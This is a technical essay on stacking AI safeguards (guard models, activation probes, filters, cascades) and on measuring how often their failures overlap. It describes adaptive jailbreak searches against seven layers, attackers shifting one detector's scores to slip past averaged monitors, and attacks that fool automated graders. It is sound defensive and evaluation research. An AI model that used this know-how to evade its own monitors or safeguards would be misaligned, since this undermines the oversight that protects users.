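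Because cases vary in difficulty, detectors' errors are not conditionally independent, and adding their log likelihood ratios counts shared evidence twice. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful and two detectors flag the same message. The probability that it is harmful is 89 percent if their errors are independent, but only 16 percent if their misses and false flags are both correlated at 0.43. Adding the logarithms would therefore greatly overstate the evidence from the second flag. Choosing the threshold on real traffic can correct the total false-positive rate, but the detectors' relative weights may still be wrong.

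The likelihood ratio remains optimal for correlated detectors, but the designer has to estimate it for the detectors jointly. That takes many more examples, especially of harmful cases, or a model that learns the weights from labelled data. *Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Correlated Biometric Classifiers* (Veeramachaneni et al.) searches for the thresholds and the voting rule together. On correlated classifiers, this method did well against both a likelihood-ratio rule with thresholds fixed beforehand and a plain average of scores.

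Learned weights can be negative. In the bell-curve model, the best weight for the weaker of two detectors is negative when their correlation exceeds the ratio of its separation to the stronger one's. The combination then uses the weaker detector's score to subtract noise that the two share. This is fine on ordinary traffic but dangerous against an attacker, because a request that the weaker detector scores as more suspicious gets a lower total.

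Cunningham and colleagues combined language-model safeguards by averaging logits. A logit is ln(p/(1−p)), where p is a detector's estimated probability of harm, so adding logits resembles adding log-likelihood ratios if the estimates are well calibrated. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, an activation probe combined with a small external classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone, and fewer than two external classifiers combined. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

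A plain average can also make detection worse. When Karne averaged monitors' rankings, combining the strongest guard with Llama Guard 3 raised the number of missed requests from 153 to 305 out of 344. Equal weighting gives a poor detector as much influence as a good one, so the detectors need to be similar in quality or weighted by quality.

### Cascades

A cascade that blocks a case only when both stages flag it is an "all" rule with a loose first threshold. In the bell-curve example, a first stage that escalates 10 percent of harmless traffic catches 99 percent of harmful cases. If the second stage keeps its original threshold and errors are independent, the cascade catches 89 percent of harmful cases and flags 0.1 percent of harmless traffic. Loosening the second threshold until the cascade flags 1 percent of harmless traffic raises the catch rate to 98 percent. The second detector, which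 takes more compute, still runs on only 10 percent of harmless traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage can tolerate many more false positives than a detector that blocks requests itself, because it escalates flagged cases instead of refusing them. The second stage never receives what the first lets through, so it can't correct the first stage's misses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. On escalated cases, their production version averages the two stages' scores.

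In a cascade, the second stage receives only the harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 10 percent of harmless traffic, and this includes all of the 1 percent that the second stage would flag on its own, the second stage will wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless traffic it receives. The cascade's false-positive rate is then 1 percent, ten times the 0.1 percent expected if the two stages' errors were independent. A second stage with more context than the first may avoid some of this overlap.

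### When an attacker shifts the scores

All these calculations assume that the traffic used to choose weights and thresholds resembles the traffic in deployment. An attacker can break that assumption by changing one detector's scores without changing the others.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, tested an identity check that combined face and fingerprint scores. They used real scores from 517 people and a likelihood-ratio rule that assumed the two scores were conditionally independent. At a threshold that accepted 90 percent of genuine users, the system was supposed to accept 0.1 percent of impostors. When they simulated impostors with a perfect copy of the target's face, it accepted 10 percent. With a perfect copy of the fingerprint, it accepted about 70 percent, even though the face score was still an impostor's. They acknowledge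 that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but the result contradicts the common belief that an attacker has to defeat every part of a combined system.

The same thing happens in the two-detector example if an attacker makes harmful requests look like ordinary harmless ones to the first detector while the second works as before. With the total false-positive rate still at 1 percent and independent scores, averaging now misses 41 percent of harmful cases, up from 0.3 percent. The "any" rule misses 15 percent, up from 2.3 percent, and the "all" rule misses 90 percent. Averaging is therefore no longer the best rule, as it was on ordinary traffic. If the attacker can make requests look even more innocent than ordinary traffic, averaging misses more still, because a very low score from one detector can outweigh a high score from the other. Under an "any" rule, a low score can't cancel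 another detector's flag.

Learned weights can increase this risk by concentrating on whichever detector was most informative in training. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) starts from the argument that more even weights are safer, because an attacker can change how informative a feature is. It examines whether training many classifiers on random subsets of the data or features evens out a spam filter's weights. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) proposes adding classifiers trained only on legitimate cases. The combined system draws a tighter boundary around legitimate cases, so a malicious case has to resemble them more closely to pass. In tests on spam and malware, this improved security without much loss of ordinary accuracy. It may be harder to apply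 to a general chatbot, whose harmless traffic is far more varied.

### Choosing a rule for each layer

Some layers leave the designer little choice of combining rule. If the protected model refuses, there is no harmful answer for a fusion rule to release, so trained refusal works as a veto whatever the other layers do. Account checks are also vetoes, because they act before there is any text to score. Adding a classifier that blocks requests by itself puts all three under an "any" rule, and false refusals accumulate as more such layers are added.

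A veto suits a detector for harm so severe that even one miss is intolerable, if its threshold is strict enough or its subject narrow enough to keep false refusals acceptable. A word list usually works better as the first stage of a cascade, because as a veto it would block a nurse who asks how to treat a poisoning. Pooling scores suits guard models and probes that screen all traffic, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless and one moderate flag is weak evidence. In the example with one harmful message in a thousand, if one of two independent detectors flags a message and the other passes it, the probability that the message is harmful is below 1 percent.

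Designers can also combine pooling with vetoes. In the bell-curve example, suppose the averaged score uses half of the 1 percent budget and each detector uses a quarter to veto on its most extreme scores. With independent scores, this combination misses less than 0.6 percent of harmful cases on ordinary traffic. If an attacker makes harmful requests look ordinary to one detector, the combination misses about 19 percent, which is close to the "any" rule's 15 percent and less than half of what averaging alone misses.

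## Measuring how often one safeguard misses what another missed

The calculations so far used an assumed value for the overlap between two layers' misses. To measure it, a tester runs harmful cases through the first layer, keeps the ones it misses, and counts how many of those the second layer misses too. Dividing that count by the number of cases the first layer missed gives the conditional bypass rate. The tester has to run both layers on the same cases and record the result for each case, not just the totals.

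Yang's counts on 560 harmful agent actions, which treat an escalation to a human as a catch, show why total misses aren't enough for choosing which safeguards to combine. One language-model judge missed 59 of the actions, a second judge also missed 59, and a layer of written rules missed 75. The rules look like the better partner for the first judge despite their higher total, because they missed only 7 of the 59 actions it missed, a conditional bypass rate of 12 percent. The second judge missed 29 of those 59, or 49 percent. The rate also depends on which layer comes first, since the 7 actions missed by both the first judge and the rules are 12 percent of the judge's misses but 9 percent of the rules'.

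Some published estimates multiply the layers' separate scores anyway. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for a seven-layer stack around government chatbots, takes bypass rates for several layers from the literature and combines them as if the layers failed independently, though it warns that this assumption needs critical examination. Another problem is that scores from different studies come from different test cases.

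### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Because an attacker words the same harmful aim differently for each layer, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability** is the extent to which the same harmful aims get past each layer when an attacker works on each layer separately.
- **Prompt-level co-failure** is the extent to which two layers both miss when they receive an identical prompt.
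- **The assembled-stack residual** is the share of harmful aims that get through when an attacker works on the whole stack.

The joint-miss formula and the conditional bypass rate describe safeguards failing on the same prompt. Researchers can easily measure something else by accident. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that in an earlier version of their work they attacked each layer separately, with inputs that differed by construction, but described the layers as failing "on the same inputs".

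The table shows four invented stacks of two layers each. For each stack, testers try to achieve 100 harmful aims against each layer separately. They then pool the prompts that succeeded and run both layers on the whole pool. Finally, they attack the assembled stack.

| Invented stack | Aims that get past both layers, attacked separately | Pooled prompts that both layers miss | Aims that get past the assembled stack |
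|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| D | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single number, so no two of the quantities determine the third. In stack A, attackers can get every aim past each layer separately, but only with wording that the other layer catches, and no wording defeats both. Stack B gives the same results in the first two tests, but an attacker who faces both layers at once finds new wording that defeats both for half of the aims. In stack C, the pooled prompts defeat both layers when testers run the layers side by side. In deployment, the first layer rewrites each prompt before the second receives it, so half of the attacks fail. In stack D, the separate attacks on the two layers each run out of attempts after succeeding on a different half of the aims, but every prompt they find defeats both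 layers. The attack on the assembled stack also runs out of attempts after succeeding on half of the aims.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful cases and the first layer misses 20 of them. Only those 20 provide information about the conditional bypass rate. If the second layer catches all 20, the estimate is zero, but the true rate could be well above that. If the true rate is r, the probability of 20 catches in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. The largest r that still gives this result at least 5 percent of the time is

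r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If the second layer catches all 20 harmful cases that the first layer missed, the conditional bypass rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the second layer misses 2 percent of harmful cases overall and the layers fail independently, the conditional rate would also be 2 percent. Zero joint misses in 20 cases is compatible with both that rate and one seven times as high. A single joint miss would raise the upper limit to about 22 percent.

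The table gives the number of cases needed to establish lower limits, on the optimistic assumption that the tester finds no joint misses.

| Upper limit on the conditional bypass rate | First-layer misses needed | Harmful cases needed if the first layer misses 2% | Harmful cases needed if it misses 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | 29,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 149,500 |

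A better first layer leaves fewer misses to test the second layer on, which makes it harder to measure what the second layer adds. The second layer only has to run on those misses, so most of the expense is in finding and labelling harmful cases. A tester could get more misses by making the first layer less strict. But the extra cases, which the first layer normally catches, are probably easier for the second layer too, so the test would underestimate how often the second layer misses what the first one missed.

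The joint miss rate has a tighter limit because all 1,000 cases count towards it. With zero joint misses in 1,000 cases, the rate is at most 0.3 percent. Developers might like to claim a much lower rate, since two layers that each miss 1 percent would jointly miss 0.01 percent if they failed independently. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates that confirming a rate of 0.01 percent takes 29,956 independent cases without a failure. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 cases.

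Independence is a hard condition to meet because people often build test sets by rewording a modest number of templates. Kaur suggests dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, but treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. If the 20 misses come from two templates of ten cases each and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 10.5 independent cases, and the upper limit rises from 14 to roughly 25 percent. First-layer misses may well be more clustered than the test set as a whole, since a layer that misses one version of a trick is likely to miss the others. In the worst case, all 20 are versions of a single trick that the second layer always treats alike, so they count as one case and the upper limit is 95 percent.

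Testers also have to decide what counts as one case. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from the card how often a user would receive a harmful response.

### Errors that imitate shared failure

Attack programs usually make random choices, but they tend to succeed on the same easy aims each time. When two layers are attacked separately, their failures will therefore be correlated even if neither layer has any effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate this baseline correlation by running the same attack several times against the model with no safeguard and correlating the runs. On their main test model the baseline φ was 0.62, so a φ of 0.6 between two layers would not be evidence of a shared weakness.

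The baseline needs more than two runs. On the second model, the first two runs gave a baseline of 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run added estimates of 0.24 and 0.17. Eight pairs then exceeded the new average, but the baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion. Each run also needs its own random seed. In an earlier version of the work, layers shared a seed, so two layers that never intervened would replay the same attack and appear to fail together.

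Even a correlation above the baseline could come from case difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate the two with a model in which the log-odds that aim i gets past layer d are

α_d + u_i

Here α_d describes how easily the layer fails in general, and u_i describes how easily the aim succeeds against any layer. The model assumes that layers fail independently once difficulty is known, so it predicts the φ that difficulty alone would produce. The tester compares this prediction with the observed φ so that a designer doesn't blame two layers' similarity for failures that any replacement would share.

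The split between difficulty and other factors is uncertain, though. Yang scored each case's difficulty by how many layers missed it, excluding the two being compared so that their own failures couldn't affect the score. Difficulty explained 32 to 62 percent of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which layers were included in the score and how Yang counted escalations.

Another error comes from layers that block nothing at their chosen thresholds. If two layers let every prompt through, the protected model gives the same responses behind both, so their φ is 1 and they appear to share a blind spot perfectly. Running the same prompts through the unprotected system reveals the error, because each layer also has a φ of 1 with that system. The same comparison identifies layers that block many prompts but stop few attacks that would have succeeded. On the second model, one probe blocked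 514 of 800 attack prompts, nearly all of which would have failed anyway. For similar reasons, a monitor's catch rate is more informative when measured on requests that the protected model answers.

Tests that count harmful responses rather than blocked prompts also depend on a grader, usually another language model, to decide which responses are harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader changed its harmful-or-harmless label in 4.7 percent of repeated calls on the same response. These changes could make layers appear to differ even when they returned identical text, so Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each distinct response a single label, based on the majority of five judgments. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader rated 167 of those harmful, so counting all 240 as safe would have hidden many successful attacks.

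When true misses are rare, small grading errors can greatly distort the conditional bypass rate. Suppose the first layer misses 20 of 1,000 cases and the second layer misses 10 of those 20, so the true rate is 50 percent. If the grader wrongly marks 1 percent of the other 980 cases as first-layer misses, the tester records about 30 first-layer misses. The measured rate is then about 33 percent (10 of 30) if the grader makes no such errors on the second layer's results, or about 67 percent (20 of 30) if it repeats the same errors there.

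A grader's errors can also make one system look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 60 and 46 percent, because the grader makes different kinds of error on each system. They recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

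The number of attempts must also match. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack got a single try per request, while another got 392 tries and counted as successful if any of them worked. Even with a 1 percent chance per try, at least one success in 392 tries is almost certain.

Finally, the thresholds have to stay fixed. A tester who adjusts them after seeing the harmful cases can make a pair look better than it will be in use, and each adjustment changes which cases count as misses. Setting them beforehand on separate harmless text, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, avoids this, but the false-positive rate can still differ widely from one collection of harmless text to another. One of their probes, set to block 1 percent of general instructions, blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in their main benchmark. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the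 Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports an even larger shift. A probe whose threshold was set on harmless prompts that sound alarming flagged 59 percent of harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, while the model itself refused 4 percent of them.

### A protocol for developers

1. Before testing, write down which harms the test covers, what counts as a miss, how to count an escalation to a human, and the highest conditional bypass rate that would justify adding the second layer. Use that rate to work out how many first-layer misses the test needs.
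2. Collect harmful cases from many unrelated sources or templates, and several kinds of harmless text. Keep all of it separate from the layers' training data.
3. Set the thresholds on another collection of harmless text and freeze them. Freeze the model versions too, and log the version on every call. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version from the one requested, and in 36 of them only the log revealed it.
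4. Run every harmful case through the unprotected system and through each layer separately. Store the results case by case.
5. Grade the responses without telling the grader which layer was in place. Have people check a sample from each layer, including responses on which the grader wavered or declined to judge.
6. Count the first layer's misses and the joint misses, leaving out cases in which the unprotected system did no harm. Report both counts with an exact confidence interval, and break them down by type of request. If there are no joint misses, report only the upper limit.
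7. Estimate how much of the overlap case difficulty would produce by itself, using more than one way of scoring difficulty.
8. To find out whether the same aims can get past both layers, attack each one separately with the same number of attempts. Include at least three runs against the unprotected system.
9. Attack the assembled stack, with its layers in their deployed order. Start several attacks from scratch, and run the same attack on a stack known to be weak, to check that it can find weaknesses at all.
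10. Measure false refusals on the assembled stack, because layers that alter the prompt or the response can together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

If steps 1 to 6 produce the earlier result, where the first layer missed 20 requests and the second layer caught all of them, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the second layer misses at most about 14 percent of what the first one misses. The claim covers requests like those in the test, with the same thresholds and model versions. This result is a good reason to keep the second layer if its false refusals are tolerable.

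Yang tested whether the layers fail independently in four pairs, each consisting of a rule layer and a judge. Passing required showing that the odds ratio between their misses was within a factor of two of 1, the value for independent failures. None of the pairs passed. For three of them, 560 harmful cases were too few to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. Yang therefore reports only that the study detected no coupling in these pairs, which isn't evidence that the layers fail independently.

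The restriction to requests like those in the test also matters. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of real user queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but little public data on real attacks is available for comparison.

Claims about attackers have to come from step 9. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, combining the layers' separate results underestimated what got through the assembled stack in every comparison with enough data to tell. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack on the stack depends on how well the attack distinguishes weak stacks from strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the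 system is weak by nine. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of strong systems, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. A hundred prompts within one campaign don't multiply this evidence, because the attacker chooses each prompt in light of the last. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

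## An experiment with seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then attacked stacks built from them. In their main experiment, the safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model from 2023. They chose it because its own refusals are weak, and testers can measure how failures overlap only if the safeguards sometimes fail. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size and age that refuses much more readily.

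The 100 harmful aims came from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations. False-refusal rates are probably much higher on such closely matched prompts than on ordinary traffic.

Two of the seven layers check the prompt for unusual text. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the protected model assigns low probability, and a token-anomaly statistic checks for odd tokens without using a model. Two more layers are activation probes, one midway through the network and one near its start. A guard model with 8 billion parameters, identified in an earlier version of the study as Llama Guard 3, screens both the prompt and the response. The last two layers change how the model answers but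 don't block anything themselves. One is a refusal-priming prompt, a fixed instruction that makes refusals more likely. The other is a perturbation aggregator, which sends the model four copies of the prompt, each with a tenth of its characters altered, and returns a refusal or an answer depending on which most of the copies produce.

The attacks came from an automated search that adapts to whichever safeguard is in place. The search tried about 720 candidate prompts for each aim. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times from different random starts, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. A language model that took no part in the search graded the responses. Attack success is the share of attempts that produced a response graded harmful.

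### What each layer stopped

The table gives the results on Vicuna-7B. The second search is a different kind of automated search with a much smaller budget.

| Layer | Attack success, first search | Attack success, second search | Success of unmodified requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 7% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 3% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 3% | 15% |
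| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 7% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 3% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 7% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference to the first search, cutting its success from 74 to 3 percent. The aggregator cut it to 65 percent, a small effect but unlikely to be chance, since 43 attempts succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it. Success rates with the other five layers were all within the unprotected model's margin of error, 69 to 79 percent. Llama Guard 3's large lead is odd because it was the weakest of the four guards in Karne's main comparison.

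The middle probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the benchmark's harmful and harmless prompts. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts that the adaptive search produced. The early probe was a weak harm detector even without an adaptive attack, with an AUROC of 0.64 for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 for separating two collections of harmless text, so it seems to respond mostly to topic.

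The second search tried only 24 prompts per aim, a thirtieth of the first search's budget. As expected, it did much worse against the unprotected model, succeeding 22 percent of the time. But it did better than the first search against the guard, succeeding 19 percent of the time. A smaller budget can't explain that, so the guard must be weaker against the kind of prompt the second search produces. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81 percent of attempts still failed against the guard, but 78 percent failed with no safeguard at all, so these figures are poor evidence that the guard was still protecting much. The comparison isn't exact, since each search adapted to its target and the guard may have blocked many prompts along the way.

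The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, had no effect on the first search but cut the second search's success rate from 22 to 7 percent, the lowest figure in that column. A designer who tested with only the first search would keep the guard and discard the priming prompt, but might well do the reverse after testing with only the second. The two layers may complement each other against a mix of attacks, but measuring their correlation under a single attack would not show this.

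### Overlap between the layers' failures

When the first search attacked each layer separately, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard. A pair's φ is evidence of shared weaknesses only if it exceeds the baseline from repeated runs against the unprotected model, which averaged 0.620. Five pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026. The two probes had the highest φ, as one might expect of detectors that read the same network and learned from the same examples. But no pair is distinguishable from the baseline, because the three estimates behind the baseline differ by up to 0.094 and the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide.

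The second search led to the same verdict. Its baseline was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030.

These results don't show that the layers fail independently, since most of these pairs had a φ near 0.6 under the first search, and independent failures would give a φ near zero. The baseline is the φ a tester would measure for two layers that do nothing, because both runs attack the same bare model. A pair at the baseline therefore overlaps about as much as two useless layers. The experiment can't establish whether similar mechanisms add further overlap.

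The guard's φ values with the other six layers were all between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values don't necessarily mean that the guard fails on different aims from the other layers. The guard missed 3 percent of aims and the likelihood filter missed 72 percent, and the maximum φ for those miss rates is only about 0.11. The pair reached that maximum, which means that practically every aim that got past the guard also got past the filter.

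Case difficulty explains most of the overlap in the other 15 pairs. Their average φ was 0.585. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each aim succeeded against the unprotected model, the average fell to 0.171, a reduction of 71 percent. Their statistical model of difficulty attributes 83 percent of the overlap to it. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but it is weaker support than it looks because most of these layers had hardly any effect.

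Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled 800 prompts from one repeat of the first search and ran every layer on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, the token-anomaly statistic blocked 7, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard blocked 786. When a layer blocks almost nothing, whether an attack succeeds depends almost entirely on how hard its aim is to achieve against the bare model. The 71 percent therefore mostly reflects Vicuna-7B and the benchmark, and it is a poor guide to how much two safeguards would overlap if both were intervening.

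Only the guard, the priming prompt and the aggregator changed many outcomes. Diversity between mechanisms could have shown up in the three pairs they form, but it was barely visible. In those pairs, φ was 0.015 to 0.055 lower than predicted from how closely each layer's results matched the unprotected model's. These figures come from a single repeat, so they could easily be noise.

The thresholds made at least one layer, the token-anomaly statistic, less active than it could have been. In the earlier version of the study, Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds on the benchmark's own harmless prompts, which gave this layer a stricter threshold, and the search succeeded against it 35 percent of the time. When they used general instructions instead, the success rate rose to 64 percent. A stack of layers with stricter thresholds might show quite different correlations, but it would also produce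 more false refusals.

### Attacking the assembled stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the first search against whole stacks, where an attack succeeds only if every layer lets it through. For comparison, they predicted each stack's result by counting the aims that had succeeded against all of its layers in the separate tests. This prediction accounts for overlap, so it gives a much higher attack success rate than multiplying the layers' separate rates would.

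| Stack | Let through | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

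The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts (2.3 percent), compared with 9 (3.0 percent) for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other six layers also had little opportunity to help, since the guard left only nine successful attempts for them to stop.

The stack without the guard is more informative. It let through 57.3 percent, better than the 64.7 percent for its best layer, the aggregator, but worse than the 47.3 percent predicted from the separate tests. The gain over the aggregator is uncertain because the margins of error overlap (51 to 62 percent for the stack, 59 to 70 percent for the aggregator). The shortfall against the prediction is much less likely to be chance (p = 0.0018). None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

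Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. But the randomness of the search could produce much of it without any interaction. Suppose two layers do nothing at all. A stack of both would let through 74 percent, the same as the bare model. Two separate searches, each with a 74 percent success rate and a φ of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on

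0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

or about 67 percent of aims. The prediction would then be 7 points too low, simply because it requires two random searches to succeed where the attacker needs only one. The measured gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. For the six-layer stack, six separate searches all have to succeed, so a larger gap is to be expected, and it was 10 points. Either way, the prediction makes the stack look safer than it is.

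The earlier version of the study found an error in the other direction. Based on the separate tests, 19 percent of attacks should have got past the six layers, but the search got none through. The two versions differ in their thresholds and in how the search ran, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal. The zero result also applied only to one search with one budget, as Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledged at the time. Yang still cites the earlier version, in which φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, so readers may come across both sets of results.

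### False refusals in the full stack

When the layers ran separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. If the layers' refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81, so the layers tend to refuse the same harmless prompts. Under an "any" rule, this overlap means the stack refuses fewer harmless prompts.

Combining the layers eliminated the benefit. The full stack refused 83 of the 100 prompts in all three repeats, including the 60 that at least one layer had refused by itself and 23 that no single layer had refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the two layers that change how the model answers. The priming prompt makes the model more inclined to refuse, and the aggregator then gives it garbled copies of the request, so a prompt that would be answered after either change alone may be refused after both. The probes also read activations that the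 other layers have already altered. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the interactions one by one. The six layers without the guard refused 82 prompts, so the guard was not the main cause.

The results were worse still on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmless requests. The full stack refused 398 of them (99.5 percent), compared with the 90 percent predicted from the separate tests. The guard alone refused 35 percent, and Vicuna-7B with no safeguards refused 16 percent.

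The full stack stopped two more attacks out of 300 than the guard alone, but it also refused 57 more of the 100 harmless prompts. No developer would accept that trade, but nobody proposed deploying this stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed included two surface filters and two probes to compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones. Leaving out the priming prompt, which caused 39 refusals by itself, would presumably reduce false refusals a good deal. The separate tests underestimated both false refusals and successful attacks.

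### How far to trust the grading

The automated grader was inconsistent, and a second grader agreed with it on only 78 to 87 percent of responses in the main experiment. One of the two researchers therefore labelled 618 responses by hand, without seeing the grader's verdict or which safeguard was in place. Most were hard cases for the grader. The researcher agreed with the grader's majority judgment 56 percent of the time when its five repeated judgments had split, which is no better than chance, and 79 percent of the time when they were unanimous. The researcher also labelled more responses harmful than the grader did, 494 compared with 402.

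*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders against 6,642 human labels, found errors in the opposite direction. One automated grader had marked every response in the audit harmful, but human labellers rated 5,205 of them harmless. Four other graders tested on such responses often had accuracy close to chance. The audit left out responses that the first grader had marked safe, so it could not show how many harmful ones that grader had missed. It also found that attacks that draw very many responses, or use a grader's verdicts to guide the search, can succeed partly by fooling the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept their grader out of the search, which removes the most direct version of this problem.

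The true success rate against the unprotected Vicuna-7B could therefore be some way above or below 74 percent. Grading errors matter less for the main conclusions. The guard blocked 96 percent of the first search's prompts before there was a response to grade, so grading errors can't explain the 3 percent success rate against it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed substituted human labels where they had them, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair without the guard exceeded it. But a gap of two or three points between the weaker layers means very little.

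### What changed on the second model

Without safeguards, the first search succeeded against Llama-2-7B in only 15 percent of attempts, which made the baseline on this model too unstable to use. Difficulty explained 34 percent of the association between pairs without the guard on Llama-2-7B, compared with 71 percent on Vicuna-7B, so neither figure is necessarily typical of safeguards.

The full stack let through none of the 300 attempts, and the guard alone let through 1.3 percent. Without the guard, the other six layers let through 6.3 percent, again well above the 1.3 percent predicted from separate tests. The priming prompt alone let through 5.3 percent, so the five extra layers brought no measurable benefit. The false-refusal test was not useful here because Llama-2-7B refused half of the benchmark's harmless prompts without any safeguards, and the full stack refused all of them.

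Some layers also behaved quite differently on the two models. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 of the 800 pooled prompts on Vicuna-7B but 295 of the pooled prompts on Llama-2-7B, including some that would otherwise have succeeded.

On Vicuna-7B, the aggregator reduced the success rate of the same set of prompts from 76 to 54 percent, but on Llama-2-7B it may have made attacks more successful. Prompts from the search that had adapted to the aggregator succeeded 42 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. This difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and there was almost no difference for prompts from the search against the unprotected model. Still, there is a plausible mechanism. The aggregator is designed on the assumption that altering a prompt will disrupt the attack. If the alterations disrupt the model's refusal instead, most of the altered copies will get an answer,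 and the aggregator will return one of those answers.

Both models are small and more than three years old, and every attack consisted of a single message. The experiment did not include layers trained for the particular model or reviews of accounts over many conversations, both of which are available to developers of current frontier models. Repeating the experiment on a stack with these safeguards would be difficult because strong layers produce too few misses to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider measuring overlap between strong safeguards an unsolved problem.

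## Secrecy, randomization and frequent change

The searches in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment adapted to a known safeguard. Developers can make adapting harder by hiding which safeguards exist, hiding which one blocked a request, choosing safeguards or thresholds at random, or replacing them often.

| Tactic | What the attacker lacks | What weakens the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding which safeguards exist | A known target to practise on | Common designs are easy to guess |
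| Hiding which one blocked a request | Knowledge of which layer remains to be defeated | The wording and timing of a refusal can reveal its source |
| Random choice of safeguards or thresholds | Certainty that a prompt that worked once will work again | Free retries |
| Frequent replacement | Time to use an attack after finding it | Attacks that also work on the replacement |

### Random choice compared with running everything

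Suppose a stack has two layers but runs only one, chosen at random, on each request. Running both would catch everything the random choice catches, plus the harmful requests that only the unchosen layer would have caught. In the earlier bell-curve example with correlated scores, the random choice misses 10 percent of harmful requests, as either layer would alone, while running both misses 7.4 percent at the same false-positive rate.

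Random thresholds do worse than a fixed one on ordinary traffic. If one of these detectors switches at random between a strict setting that flags 1.9 percent of harmless traffic and a lenient one that flags 0.1 percent, it still flags 1 percent on average, but it misses 18 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent at a fixed threshold.

Randomization doesn't improve detection, but it can reduce cost. Suppose an expensive monitor checks a random tenth of all requests and detects every harmful request it checks. A single harmful request has a 90 percent chance of escaping it, but if someone sends 20, the monitor has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Random checks therefore suit harms that require repeated help, as OpenAI believes biological weapons do, but are a poor defence where one answer is enough.

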